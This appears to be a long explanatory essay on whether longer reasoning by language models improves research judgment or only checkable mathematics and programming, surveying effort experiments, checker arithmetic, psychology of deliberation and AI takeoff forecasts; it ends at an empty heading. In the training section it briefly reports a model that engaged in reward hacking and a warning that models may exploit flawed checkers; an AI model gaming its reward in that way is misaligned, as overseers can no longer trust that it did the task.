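# Whether Longer Reasoning Improves Research Judgment or Only Verifiable Problem Solving

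## Longer reasoning, research judgment and why the link matters

Longer reasoning means that a large language model generates more text to work on a problem before it commits to an answer or an action. Since 2024, developers have trained many models to write out their working in this way, sometimes at great length. This has raised scores by a wide margin in mathematics and programming, where a person or a program can check the answer. Much scientific work offers no such check. A researcher has to pick one question out of many, decide which experiment to run next, and interpret a graph that could mean two things. People who study AI disagree about whether longer reasoning also improves this kind of judgment, and forecasts of how quickly AI could take over AI research depend in part on the answer.

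### Ways to make a model reason for longer

The simplest way to have a model reason longer is to let it write one long chain of thought, in which each step can build on the earlier ones. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing any intermediate steps. GPT-5.5 and comparable models correctly answered about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes.

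Reasoning models began with OpenAI's o1, which the company released in an early version on 12 September 2024. Developers train these models to make use of a long chain of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that the model produces more like them. In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, rose smoothly as the model used more computation on each problem. On the 2024 exams, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem.

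A model can also make many attempts at the same problem in parallel. Voting among 64 attempts raised o1's average to 83%, and using a scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Voting works here because an AIME answer is a single whole number, so independent attempts can agree on it exactly. Programming contests show how much of the benefit can come from the checker. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many more programs, chose 50 using test cases and a scoring function, and scored 213 points; a random choice would have scored about 156. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The system didn't need to select programs beforehand, because testing them with the contest's grader showed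 which ones worked.

A model that runs code or orders experiments reasons between actions, and the program that runs the model can keep it from stopping. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built a variant of this kind in *TasteVal*, a test of how well models design experiments. While an experiment runs, the model can't go idle until it has generated at least 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) or the experiment has finished.

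Most users encounter longer reasoning as a setting called reasoning effort, which has levels such as low, medium, high and max. The setting generally guides how long a model reasons without fixing an amount, so an easy question may get only brief reasoning even at the highest level. Whichever method a developer picks, longer reasoning uses more inference compute, the computation needed to run a trained model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, contrasts this with pre-training compute, which a developer uses before anyone can use the model.

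Higher inference costs do not always mean longer reasoning. A model that repairs ten programs uses more tokens than a model that repairs one because the job is larger. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* separates the two cases. Its author expects cost to grow in step with the size of the task up to some point, much as a human's wages do. Past that point, performance levels off and each further improvement takes more and more inference compute. Only extra spending on the same task is relevant to whether longer reasoning helps.

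### What research judgment consists of

Researchers usually call research judgment "research taste", a term that invites vagueness. The forum tag page *Research Taste* defines it as an intuition that guides people towards productive lines of inquiry, which is true enough but hard to test. Jaffe and Sherburn divide it into abilities that could at least be tested one at a time: choosing ideas, designing experiments and interpreting results. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, group ideas, priorities and interpretation under experiment selection, and separate this from implementation, which covers writing the code and running and monitoring the experiment. Research judgment includes all of these except implementation.

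*TasteVal* includes a published sample task, not used in its tests, that illustrates each part. A researcher receives about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The goal is to minimize the model's error on clean text (its "loss"), with every language weighted equally. The researcher has 40 hours on one graphics processor.

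Before any of this, someone had to choose which idea to pursue. They decided to use 40 hours of processor time on the selection of training text rather than on a new architecture or a different training method.

The researcher then has to design an experiment, which is awkward because the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The first experiment in the published example gives each language an equal share of about 55 million tokens, repeats the Zulu and Basque text where it runs out, filters nothing and leaves every training setting at its default. This is unlikely to win, but it provides a baseline for later experiments. A researcher who rebalanced the languages and filtered out spam at the same time might get a better score but wouldn't know which change had caused it.

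Suppose a spam filter lowers the loss slightly. Interpreting the result means deciding whether the filter or chance caused the improvement, since two training runs with the same recipe but different random starting points end with slightly different scores. The strongest human experts Jaffe and Sherburn recruited measured this variation in their first experiment and later dismissed any single-run improvement smaller than it.

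### Three grades of checkability

These judgments differ in how, and how soon, someone can find out whether they were right. Here, a task is "checkable at once" if someone can confirm the answer immediately and with little effort. Examples are exam answers, programs with a good set of tests, and proofs in a formal language, which a computer can verify line by line.

A researcher may have an excellent argument that the spam filter will help, but she can't confirm that it will by rereading the argument. She has to train the model and check the result, which takes some hours. Training the largest models takes longer and costs far more, so she can test only a few of her ideas.

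Researchers have no agreed way to check whether a research question was worth asking. They can ask experts, count citations, or wait ten years, but each of these gives them opinions, which may still conflict. Questions that nobody pursued have no results to compare with.

The grades apply to individual judgments, not whole subjects, and a clever test can sometimes change a judgment's grade. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine taking a model whose training data end six months ago and training it to predict the most promising breakthroughs since then. That would turn a matter of opinion into something closer to a forecast with a known outcome, though they concede that ground truth for tasks like this seems really hard to get.

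### Level and gain

Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs of research ideas, each with one idea that worked and one that failed, and a model correctly picks the one that worked in 60 pairs. That score is better than chance, and it measures the model's *level*, or how good its judgment is. It doesn't show whether longer reasoning helped. The model might score 60 at every reasoning effort because it needs little reasoning to use what it knows about ideas, or it might score 51 at low effort and 60 at max. The difference between low and max is the *gain*, which is zero in the first case and nine points in the second. A model's level doesn't determine its gain, so one with weak judgment can still have a large gain. Measuring the gain requires an effort experiment, which runs the same model on the same tasks at several reasoning efforts, or with reasoning on and off.

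Much of the evidence cited for longer reasoning mixes its effect with other differences between models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of AIME problems, while o1 solved 74%. The two models differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, so the 62-point difference does not isolate the gain from longer reasoning. The curve of o1's accuracy against its own computation does, because it follows a single model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, but it also compared successive models.

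A 2024 comparison by OpenAI hinted that the benefit might be uneven. Human raters compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended requests. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares two different models, not the same model reasoning for different lengths of time.

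### Why the answer matters

AI research depends on experiments, which need scarce chips. To test a change in the training process, a team trains a model with the change and checks whether it improved. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes researchers as constantly limited in how many such runs they can do, and faster programming does little to help. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the objection with a formula from economics, in its simplest form Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ). Here Y is research output, L is labour (human or artificial), K is computing hardware, and ρ governs how far one can substitute for the other. When ρ is below zero, hardware caps output no matter how much labour is added. For example, if ρ = −1 and L and K both start at 1, multiplying labour by a thousand does not quite double output. Choosing better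 experiments raises that cap because it has the same effect as increasing K. A laboratory that learns twice as much from each run is roughly equivalent to one with twice the chips. Jaffe and Sherburn build their measure on this idea, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the experimental computing has a compute multiplier of 2. They caution that their experiments run one after another on a single chip. A multiplier of 2 therefore means half the time on the same hardware, and it does not follow that half the hardware would do the job in the same time.

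Suppose a model that reasons for ten times as long picks noticeably better experiments. Then a company with a fixed stock of chips could speed up its automated research by raising the reasoning effort, without waiting for a new data centre or a new model. Reasoning uses chips too, so the company would gain only if the extra reasoning took less compute than the experiments it saved. The TasteVal budget doesn't count the compute that the tested model spends on its own reasoning. If longer reasoning improves proofs and programs but not judgment, automated researchers would get better at choosing experiments only as fast as developers could train better models, and that training itself requires experiments.

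### Who expects what

The best-known forecasters who expect rapid AI progress work at the AI Futures Project, directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, and they fear the result. In their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), automating more coding matters less and less as experimental hardware becomes the constraint, and progress comes to depend mainly on research taste. In the extreme case, a "taste-only singularity", better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capability take less time than the last. That would require taste to improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

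Jaffe and Sherburn also credit Kokotajlo and colleagues with the point that strong returns to inference compute could keep AI research accelerating even when experimental hardware is the main limit. The forecast does not rest on this alone, since Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in 2025 that the explosion they predicted would come mainly from better software, not from more training or inference compute. They expect machine judgment to improve quickly, whether through longer reasoning or by another route.

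Their latest forecast is much more urgent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human team without AI. They were influenced most by an estimate from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that progress at the AI company Anthropic is now about twice as fast as its historical pace. From this they infer that AI itself has sped progress up by a factor of 1.7. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The figure is therefore much stronger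 evidence about work with clear scores than about the choice of research questions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this gap is the whole problem. They and their co-authors argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that benchmarks have shown progress on narrow tasks with easily verified results, while real research involves testing uncertain hypotheses, backtracking and trying unconventional approaches. They support this with a trial in which human researchers rejected both papers that AI agents wrote on their questions. They expect progress to continue quickly wherever a clear signal exists, for instance in making AI systems cheaper to run. But they doubt that it adds up to an explosion, citing Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI did half the work of research a hundred times faster and the other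 half at the old speed, research would go slightly less than twice as fast overall.

They also acknowledge that they are well known for this position, and they recruited some co-authors who do not share it. Ramez Naam, a writer who has gone through companies' data on how their own staff use AI, makes a related complaint. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that tests a machine can grade select for clearly defined tasks and leave out the messiness of real work.

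The camps agree more about the difficulty of training research judgment than their headlines suggest. Kokotajlo and Lifland said in 2025 that it is easier to tell whether code passes its tests than whether research contributes to a field. They gave a 30% chance that going from a superhuman programmer to a superhuman researcher would be a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, and guessed that even then human researchers would need years, not decades, to solve it. Narayanan and Kapoor's group treat the same difficulty as unresolved and leave open how quickly more targeted training or better surrounding software might overcome it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long judgment will lag behind programming, and an experiment that varies reasoning effort can test one proposed way of shortening that lag.

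## Theoretical reasons for and against a gain in judgment

### Trying and checking

The simplest reason to expect longer reasoning to help is that it gives a model more tries. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker recognizes any right answer. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, the model succeeds with probability 0.88 after 20 attempts and 0.99 after 44, even though its chance on each attempt has not changed. Something similar can happen inside a single chain of thought, when the model tries an approach, runs into a contradiction and starts again.

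Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that misreads a problem once will probably misread it again. Even so, repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) eventually produced at least one right answer for more than 95% of problems.

A perfect checker inflates the score of any model that uses it, though. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, gave GPT-4o five attempts at each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and counted a success if any attempt was right. By that rule, GPT-4o came within about 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's single-attempt score. Most of that result comes from the checker, because GPQA is multiple choice with four options and a program guessing at random five times would score about 76%.

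Now suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are right and 900 are wrong. The checker accepts 90 of the right answers and 270 of the wrong ones, so only a quarter of the 360 accepted answers are right. A system that keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer is therefore right at most 25% of the time, and it nearly reaches that limit within ten attempts. Further attempts add almost nothing, because each accepted answer has the same 25% chance of being right. To match the 88% success rate with a perfect checker, this checker would have to accept no more than about 1.4% of wrong answers.

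Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a ceiling in programming, where the checks are supposed to be good. They had models write at least 200 programs for each exercise in a standard benchmark, kept those that passed the benchmark's own tests, and ran them against a much larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models had more programs that passed the first tests and failed the second. In many cases a weak model with unlimited attempts would still have scored below a strong model with one. When each wrong program that passed the first tests also counted as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation were free. The exercises that need many attempts are the hard ones, and on those a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The models are old and the ceiling will have moved, but any checker that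 accepts some wrong answers imposes one.

Voting needs no checker, but it returns the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) analyzes this limit. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among thousands of attempts is almost never right, so it does worse than a single attempt. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the accuracy of both voting and selection by a scoring model levelled off before 100 samples, while the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples kept growing.

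Using longer reasoning to check an answer repeatedly would work very well if the checker's errors were independent. In the example, the odds that an accepted answer is right are one to three after one check. Each further independent check that the answer passes multiplies those odds by three, because the checker passes right answers three times as often as wrong ones. The chance that the answer is right rises to 50% after two checks, 75% after three and 90% after four. But when a model evaluates its own research idea, the checker has the same knowledge and blind spots as whatever produced the idea. If it accepts a bad idea because of a misconception, it will accept it on the fourth reading too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify* (2026) adds correlated errors to the usual model of repeated attempts for this kind of case. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that more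 samples can make a good option more likely to appear without making it easier to recognize. Reliable selection needs a further signal, such as the result of running the code, a proof check, or the judgment of a reviewer with information about the task.

The 25% ceiling looks dismal as an exam result. In a laboratory it would be rather welcome, because a researcher doesn't have to stop at the accepted answer: she can run the experiment. Suppose again that one idea in ten works. If she tests ideas in random order she needs ten experiments per success on average. If the imperfect checker screens them first, one in four of the survivors works and she needs only four. She has to think of about eleven ideas to get four past the screen, but ideas cost a model very little. Expressed as a compute multiplier, the saving is worth 2.5 if all the experiments cost the same. (A model that ranks its ideas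 and tests only the top one gains by an amount that depends on how closely its ranking follows the results.)

An unreliable checker can still be valuable for research judgment. Longer reasoning would make it more valuable only if it let the model reject more of the bad ideas, which requires some basis for recognizing them.

### What thinking cannot supply

The statement of a mathematical problem determines its answer, so enough reasoning from the definitions could in principle produce it. The result of a training run may depend on facts that the question doesn't state. For example, whether a spam filter improves a small language model depends on how much of the raw text is spam and whether the filter also removes legitimate text in Zulu. If these facts are in neither the prompt nor its training data, a reasoning model can't deduce them, however long it reasons.

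Information theory has an exact version of this argument, called the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the result of the experiment, K everything the model has to go on (its trained weights and the prompt), and T the text it generates while reasoning. The model produces T from K, plus some random choices that have nothing to do with Y. It follows that

I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; K),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Reasoning can bring out what K contains about the result, but it can't add to it.

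Random variation between runs separately limits how well anyone can predict the result of a single comparison. Suppose recipe A is better than recipe B on average by one standard deviation of a single run's score. A forecaster who knew both averages exactly would still pick the winner only about three times in four when each recipe is run once. If the true difference were half as large, she would be right 64% of the time. With the same knowledge, her accuracy in the first case would rise to 92% if four runs of each recipe were averaged. A model that scores 70% on such a test may therefore be performing close to the best possible level or far below it, depending on how noisy the results are.

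In the worst case, outcomes are effectively unpredictable. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) call such environments "zero-validity" and give the future price of individual shares and long-term political forecasts as close approximations. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study, in which highly educated experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task rather than the experts. The twentieth century would surely have gone differently if the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

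In machine-learning research, the description of an idea does carry information about whether it will work. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, each with a known winner. A small model that they trained on past pairs picked the winner in 77.1% of the test pairs, where guessing would get half. Their set contains only pairs whose scores were at least about 0.8 standard deviations apart, so it leaves out the close calls, which are presumably the ones researchers most want help with. GPT-5, a far larger model without this training, got 61.1%. The small model's advantage seems to come from training on more than 10,000 labelled examples, which add to K, the kind of improvement the inequality allows.

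### How much of judgment is computation

However, the inequality only sets an upper limit, and a model that answers quickly may fall far short of it. The poor results that Redwood Research got from models without a chain of thought are consistent with this. Much of what these models could infer from facts they have is missing from their answers.

Much of experimental design can be worked out by reasoning. In the sample task from *TasteVal*, equal shares for all nine languages would make the small model read each Zulu text between four and five times. A researcher can find this by division but may miss it in a hurry. Confounds can be missed in the same way. If a spam filter deletes a third of the Mandarin text and hardly any of the Basque, a run that adds the filter also changes the balance of languages. A reasoning model can discover this from the plan alone.

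Longer reasoning may also help a model retrieve information. Each fact it writes down becomes input for the next step, so recalling one similar experiment can lead it to a second and then to the reason their results differed. This doesn't violate the inequality, because all of that information was already in K.

There is old evidence that calculation beats intuition for one part of experimental design, choosing the sample size. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1969 study in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked sophisticated methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many subjects various experiments needed. They relied on intuition, failed to apply rules they certainly knew, and chose badly. The recommendation was to compute sample sizes instead. In machine learning, a team needs about 63 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement half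 as large as the run-to-run standard deviation, at the usual 5% significance level, and I doubt many people would guess that number.

Computation can also remove inconsistency. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein also describe, Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses of patients from personality tests. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they gave the same answer to the same case every time. A language model's quick verdict on an idea also varies between samples, and longer reasoning or averaging many verdicts could remove some of that variation. This benefit ends once the verdict is stable, even if the verdict is wrong.

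It is unknown how much of research judgment consists of such computation, and the share surely varies with the stage of a project. Longer reasoning has a better chance of helping when a model has twelve finished runs to work from than when it is asked to forecast an untested idea, because the runs give it much more to compute with.

### Training where checks exist

Longer reasoning helps a model only if it has learned to use the extra length. Models learn this largely on mathematics and programming tasks, because a program can score the answers. They develop the habits of re-deriving results, trying special cases and abandoning dead ends through this training.

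Judgments that can be checked later provide a much weaker training signal than math problems. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so bad reasoning rarely reaches it by luck. Bad reasoning about which of two ideas will work is right half the time, and is then rewarded as much as good reasoning. Random variation in the results also leaves some good reasoning unrewarded. In the example above, where the better recipe wins three comparisons in four, flawless reasoning would be rewarded 75% of the time and a coin flip 50%.

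When Mule and colleagues applied reinforcement learning alone to their pairs of ideas, the model engaged in reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the task as intended) and its reasoning was incomplete. They had to train it on written examples of reasoning first. Good examples are scarce because researchers often understand why a method won only after they have seen it win. A finished paper's explanation may read like the argument that led to the result even though it was written afterwards. Stroebl and colleagues warn more generally that models trained with a flawed checker may learn to exploit its flaws. Developers can also reward answers using a rubric (a written marking scheme), but this replaces the outcome with someone's opinion of what a good answer contains.

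Judgment could still improve through transfer from subjects where answers can be checked well. Listing alternatives and testing assumptions are useful habits in any subject. But an exam problem always has an answer and includes the information needed to find it, so a model rewarded for continuing until it reaches one gets no practice in concluding that the evidence is insufficient. Results from Balachandran and colleagues hint that transfer is uneven. On GPQA, every reasoning model they tested did worse in chemistry and biology, although it used more tokens there. But lower scores don't show that reasoning helped less in those subjects, and the chemistry questions may simply be harder. Only experiments can settle whether the habits transfer.

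### When people think too much

Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar question in people. Klein had mostly studied the successes of expert intuition and Kahneman its failures, but they agreed that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings up something stored in memory. People acquire it only if the environment offers reliable cues and they get prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Stock pickers do not meet both conditions, but experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care did, and they could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive.

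A researcher's instinct about the next small experiment deserves some trust because she has seen hundreds of results within hours of her guesses, but her instinct about which research programme will matter in ten years deserves much less. A language model has read about far more experiments than anyone has run, so it might have a similar instinct. In that case, its quick answers could already be good, and longer reasoning could add little. However, published papers report successes more readily than failures, so reading them gives the model skewed practice.

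According to Kahneman and Klein, a formula tends to beat the expert where cues are weak. They do not claim that deliberation improves judgment where intuition fails. In a review of 136 studies that they cite, mechanical rules were better than clinicians in 63, about equal in 65 and worse in 8. The fire commanders Klein studied combined intuition and deliberation. They usually considered a single option, which came to mind from experience, and then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. This deliberation was useful because they had learned how flames spread from a decade of fighting fires.

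The best-known evidence that deliberation can harm judgment comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). In the first study, 49 college students tasted and rated five strawberry jams, and half of them wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it (MIT Press Reader, *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*). The students who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert ratings than the others did. In the second study, 243 students chose college courses, and both analysing reasons and rating every attribute of every course moved their choices away from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggested that giving reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while rating every attribute makes the options look more alike than they are.

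The jam study is weaker evidence against deliberation than its fame suggests. It judged the students' preferences only against expert opinion, and Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged in a follow-up that a changed attitude is not in itself a worse one. The students had also tasted the jam, and a model has no sense of taste for reasoning to override. A bolder claim, that people make complex choices better after a period of distraction than after conscious thought, has fared badly in replications. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for conditions under which it held and reported further failures to replicate it. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* also reports failures and concludes that advice not to think about complex decisions is unwarranted.

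Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested the parallel directly by giving models six tasks on which deliberation makes people worse, with and without a chain of thought. The chain of thought clearly hurt performance in three of the six. The most suggestive task for research is one in which a model learns to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicts the group 80% of the time, while the licence plate identifies each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o answering directly learned the whole list in 2.9 passes on average. With a chain of thought it needed 12.5, and in many cases it never finished within the limit of 15. It got stuck at eight out of ten, the share of vehicles that fit the 80% rule. Researchers can make a similar mistake when they defend an elegant explanation against a few data points that contradict it. Instructing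 the model to match licence plates removed the deficit.

Results on the other three tasks were mixed. One task was to spot contradictions between pairs of statements, and people without training in logic do worse at this after trying to explain the statements. With chain of thought, GPT-4o rose from 53% to 94% on one set of pairs, and Liu and colleagues attribute such gains to the formal logic in its training data. Chain of thought made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water, which people solve better by imagining the movement. Liu and colleagues suggest that models lack the relevant physical experience. These explanations fit the idea that reasoning helps when a model has relevant knowledge to use, but they were made after the fact, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus got slightly worse at spotting contradictions in most of the sets. All the models date from 2024,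 and most were prompted to reason rather than specially trained to do so. Liu and colleagues also picked the tasks because people fail at them, so the results can't show how often longer reasoning hurts in general.

### Three hypotheses

Longer reasoning may help only where answers can be checked immediately. The try-and-check arithmetic and the argument from training both support this. If so, in an experiment that varies reasoning effort, scores in mathematics and programming would rise with effort, while accuracy in forecasting experimental results would stay flat, even for the strongest models and even where a perfect forecaster could do much better. A small gain on a judgment task wouldn't refute this if the task included a calculation.

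Alternatively, longer reasoning may help generally, because most judgment is computation that a quick answer leaves out. Scores on judgment tasks would then rise with reasoning effort in both weak and strong models, from different starting points, until they approached the limit set by random variation. The rise could well be smaller than in mathematics.

The remaining hypothesis is that longer reasoning helps judgment only in models that already have the relevant knowledge, as it helped the fire commanders. If so, judgment would improve with longer reasoning in a model that knows a lot about the field and stay flat in one that knows little. A cleaner test would be to run one model at low and high effort, with and without a file of earlier results from the same line of research. If the model scored 55% at both effort levels without the file, but 60% at low effort and 70% at high effort with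 it, the knowledge would be the reason longer reasoning helped.

A flat curve from a single weak model can't distinguish the first possibility from the last, so an effort experiment needs models of different strengths. It also needs an estimate of the best achievable score. If random variation limits any forecaster to about 75%, a model that scores 72% at every effort level from low to max could gain only about three points, and its flat curve is compatible with all three hypotheses.

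## Effort experiments on problems with answer keys

All three hypotheses are compatible with longer reasoning helping on problems whose answers can be checked immediately, so tests with answer keys can't decide between them. These tests do show how large the gain gets under favourable conditions and whether it levels off even there. A few also measure something closer to judgment than their titles suggest.

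### Asking a model to think step by step

Before developers trained models to reason at length, users got a chain of thought by asking for one. For *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with an immediate answer, with 1,218 comparisons in total. On average, the chain of thought added 14.2 points in symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories combined, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

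Researchers tend to publish methods that worked, so a pool like this may overstate the gains. But Sprague and colleagues ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, and found the same pattern. The gain reached 66.9 points on a set of school word problems, but there was little or no gain on questions about common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items where the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign.

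One exception was murder mysteries, which showed a moderate gain. In these, the model has to work out from a story which suspect had motive, means and opportunity. The task is at least a little like interpreting evidence, although a simple logical rule links the clues to the culprit.

Sprague and colleagues then tested which part of the work chain of thought helped with. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program for a word problem. The model then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third version, ordinary software ran the plan. On many of the datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain. Most of it came from carrying out the plan step by step, which the software usually did better than the model.

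This is discouraging for research judgment, because choosing an experiment is more like making the plan than carrying it out. On this evidence, longer reasoning would help a researcher calculate how many runs a comparison needs, but not decide whether the comparison is worth running. The analogy is loose, though, because a school word problem more or less determines the plan for solving it, while a researcher with a new spam filter could choose from dozens of defensible experiments.

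One of their tests had no answer key. Models wrote free-form answers to varied requests, with or without planning first, and another model graded the final text from 1 to 5. Planning improved the grades only mildly, even though the requests included mathematics.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and users had to prompt them to reason. Sprague and colleagues thought the method might have reached its limits, and called for models trained more heavily to use chain of thought. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in the same month.

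### Models trained to reason

Balachandran and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether the gains from such training extended beyond mathematics. They ran four conventional models and five reasoning models on eight sets of problems. Three were AIME, GPQA and a large collection of olympiad mathematics. Three more involved scheduling a meeting under constraints, finding the way through mazes and working out where objects lie from written directions. The last two were classic search problems: satisfying a long list of logical conditions at once, and planning the shortest round trip through a set of points.

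Reasoning models did better on all eight, so the benefit extended beyond arithmetic. However, all of these problems have definite answers, and a programmer could write software to find most of them. GPQA depends more on knowledge of science, but it also has an answer key.

The advantage shrank as the problems got harder. It also varied by kind of problem, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet matching o1 on some sets but falling behind on the search problems and the olympiad collection. The amount of reasoning was a poor guide to accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens. When a single model wrote much more than usual, the extra length was sometimes a sign that the model was struggling, but it didn't necessarily cause the errors, since a hard problem can lead to both a long answer and a wrong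 one.

The perfect checker that brought GPT-4o close to the best reasoning model on GPQA also helped on the written-directions task, where taking the best of five attempts left the weakest model 5.5 points behind. The gap stayed large on AIME, the olympiad problems and both search problems. Five quick attempts evidently can't replace a long argument when each step depends on the one before. The reasoning models also improved with a perfect checker, which means they often solved a problem on one run and failed it on another.

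Newer models have improved more at formal logic than at other kinds of reasoning. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), reasoning models were nearly perfect on everyday inferences that agree with textbook logic and much weaker on those that don't. For example, people who hear "if you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" usually conclude that there will be no money without mowing, which doesn't follow in formal logic. Like the Microsoft study, this one compares different models, so it doesn't isolate the gain from longer reasoning.

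### Spending more on each attempt

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, varied how much text each of six models could process. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026, and each attempt was allowed 5 to 30 million tokens, far above the usual limits. The researchers kept reasoning effort high, so a larger budget allowed more steps and revisions but no more reasoning at each step. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version, the researchers told the model after each submission whether it was right. In the other, they told it only that the answer had been saved.

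Raising the budget from the usual level to the new limit added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. Both gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. In an older set of hacking challenges, where the model proves success by retrieving a hidden string, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

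The extra budget added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on repairing real software, and 1.3 on TerminalBench, which tests them on command-line tasks. Researchers already test these with millions of tokens, so much of the gain may come below the usual budget. That doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where raising the usual budget of 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points.

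HealthBench is the closest task to research judgment in the study. The model responds to a medical conversation, and another model awards partial credit using a marking scheme that physicians wrote for that case. McFadyen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the flat result. The models may already have used all their knowledge relevant to the case, the grader may not detect further improvements, or the set-up may be poorly suited to this kind of task. The same doubts would apply to research proposals that a model grades with a rubric.

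Their scoring was also generous, because it credited a model with its best submission even when the model had received no feedback to show which one was best. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept the right answer once they had found it, probably because a model repairing software can run the code, while one giving medical advice has nothing to test its answer against.

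When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget over ten separate HealthBench runs and counted only the best, the share of cases above a middling score rose from 50% to 78%. The models could evidently produce much better advice than they usually gave, but they had no way to identify it, and a bigger budget didn't provide one.

Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it wasn't. Without feedback, 98% of runs on that benchmark stopped because the model had given equivalent answers three times in a row, as did at least 92% on three of the other four benchmarks. Most of those runs had plenty of budget left. A researcher choosing between two year-long projects also lacks this feedback, and McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that correctness signals are less realistic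 for open-ended expert work than for code or formal proofs.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally kept improving. Three of the newer models also did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Stronger models therefore seem to gain more from longer reasoning, at least in mathematics. This is consistent with all three hypotheses.

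### Turning the effort setting up

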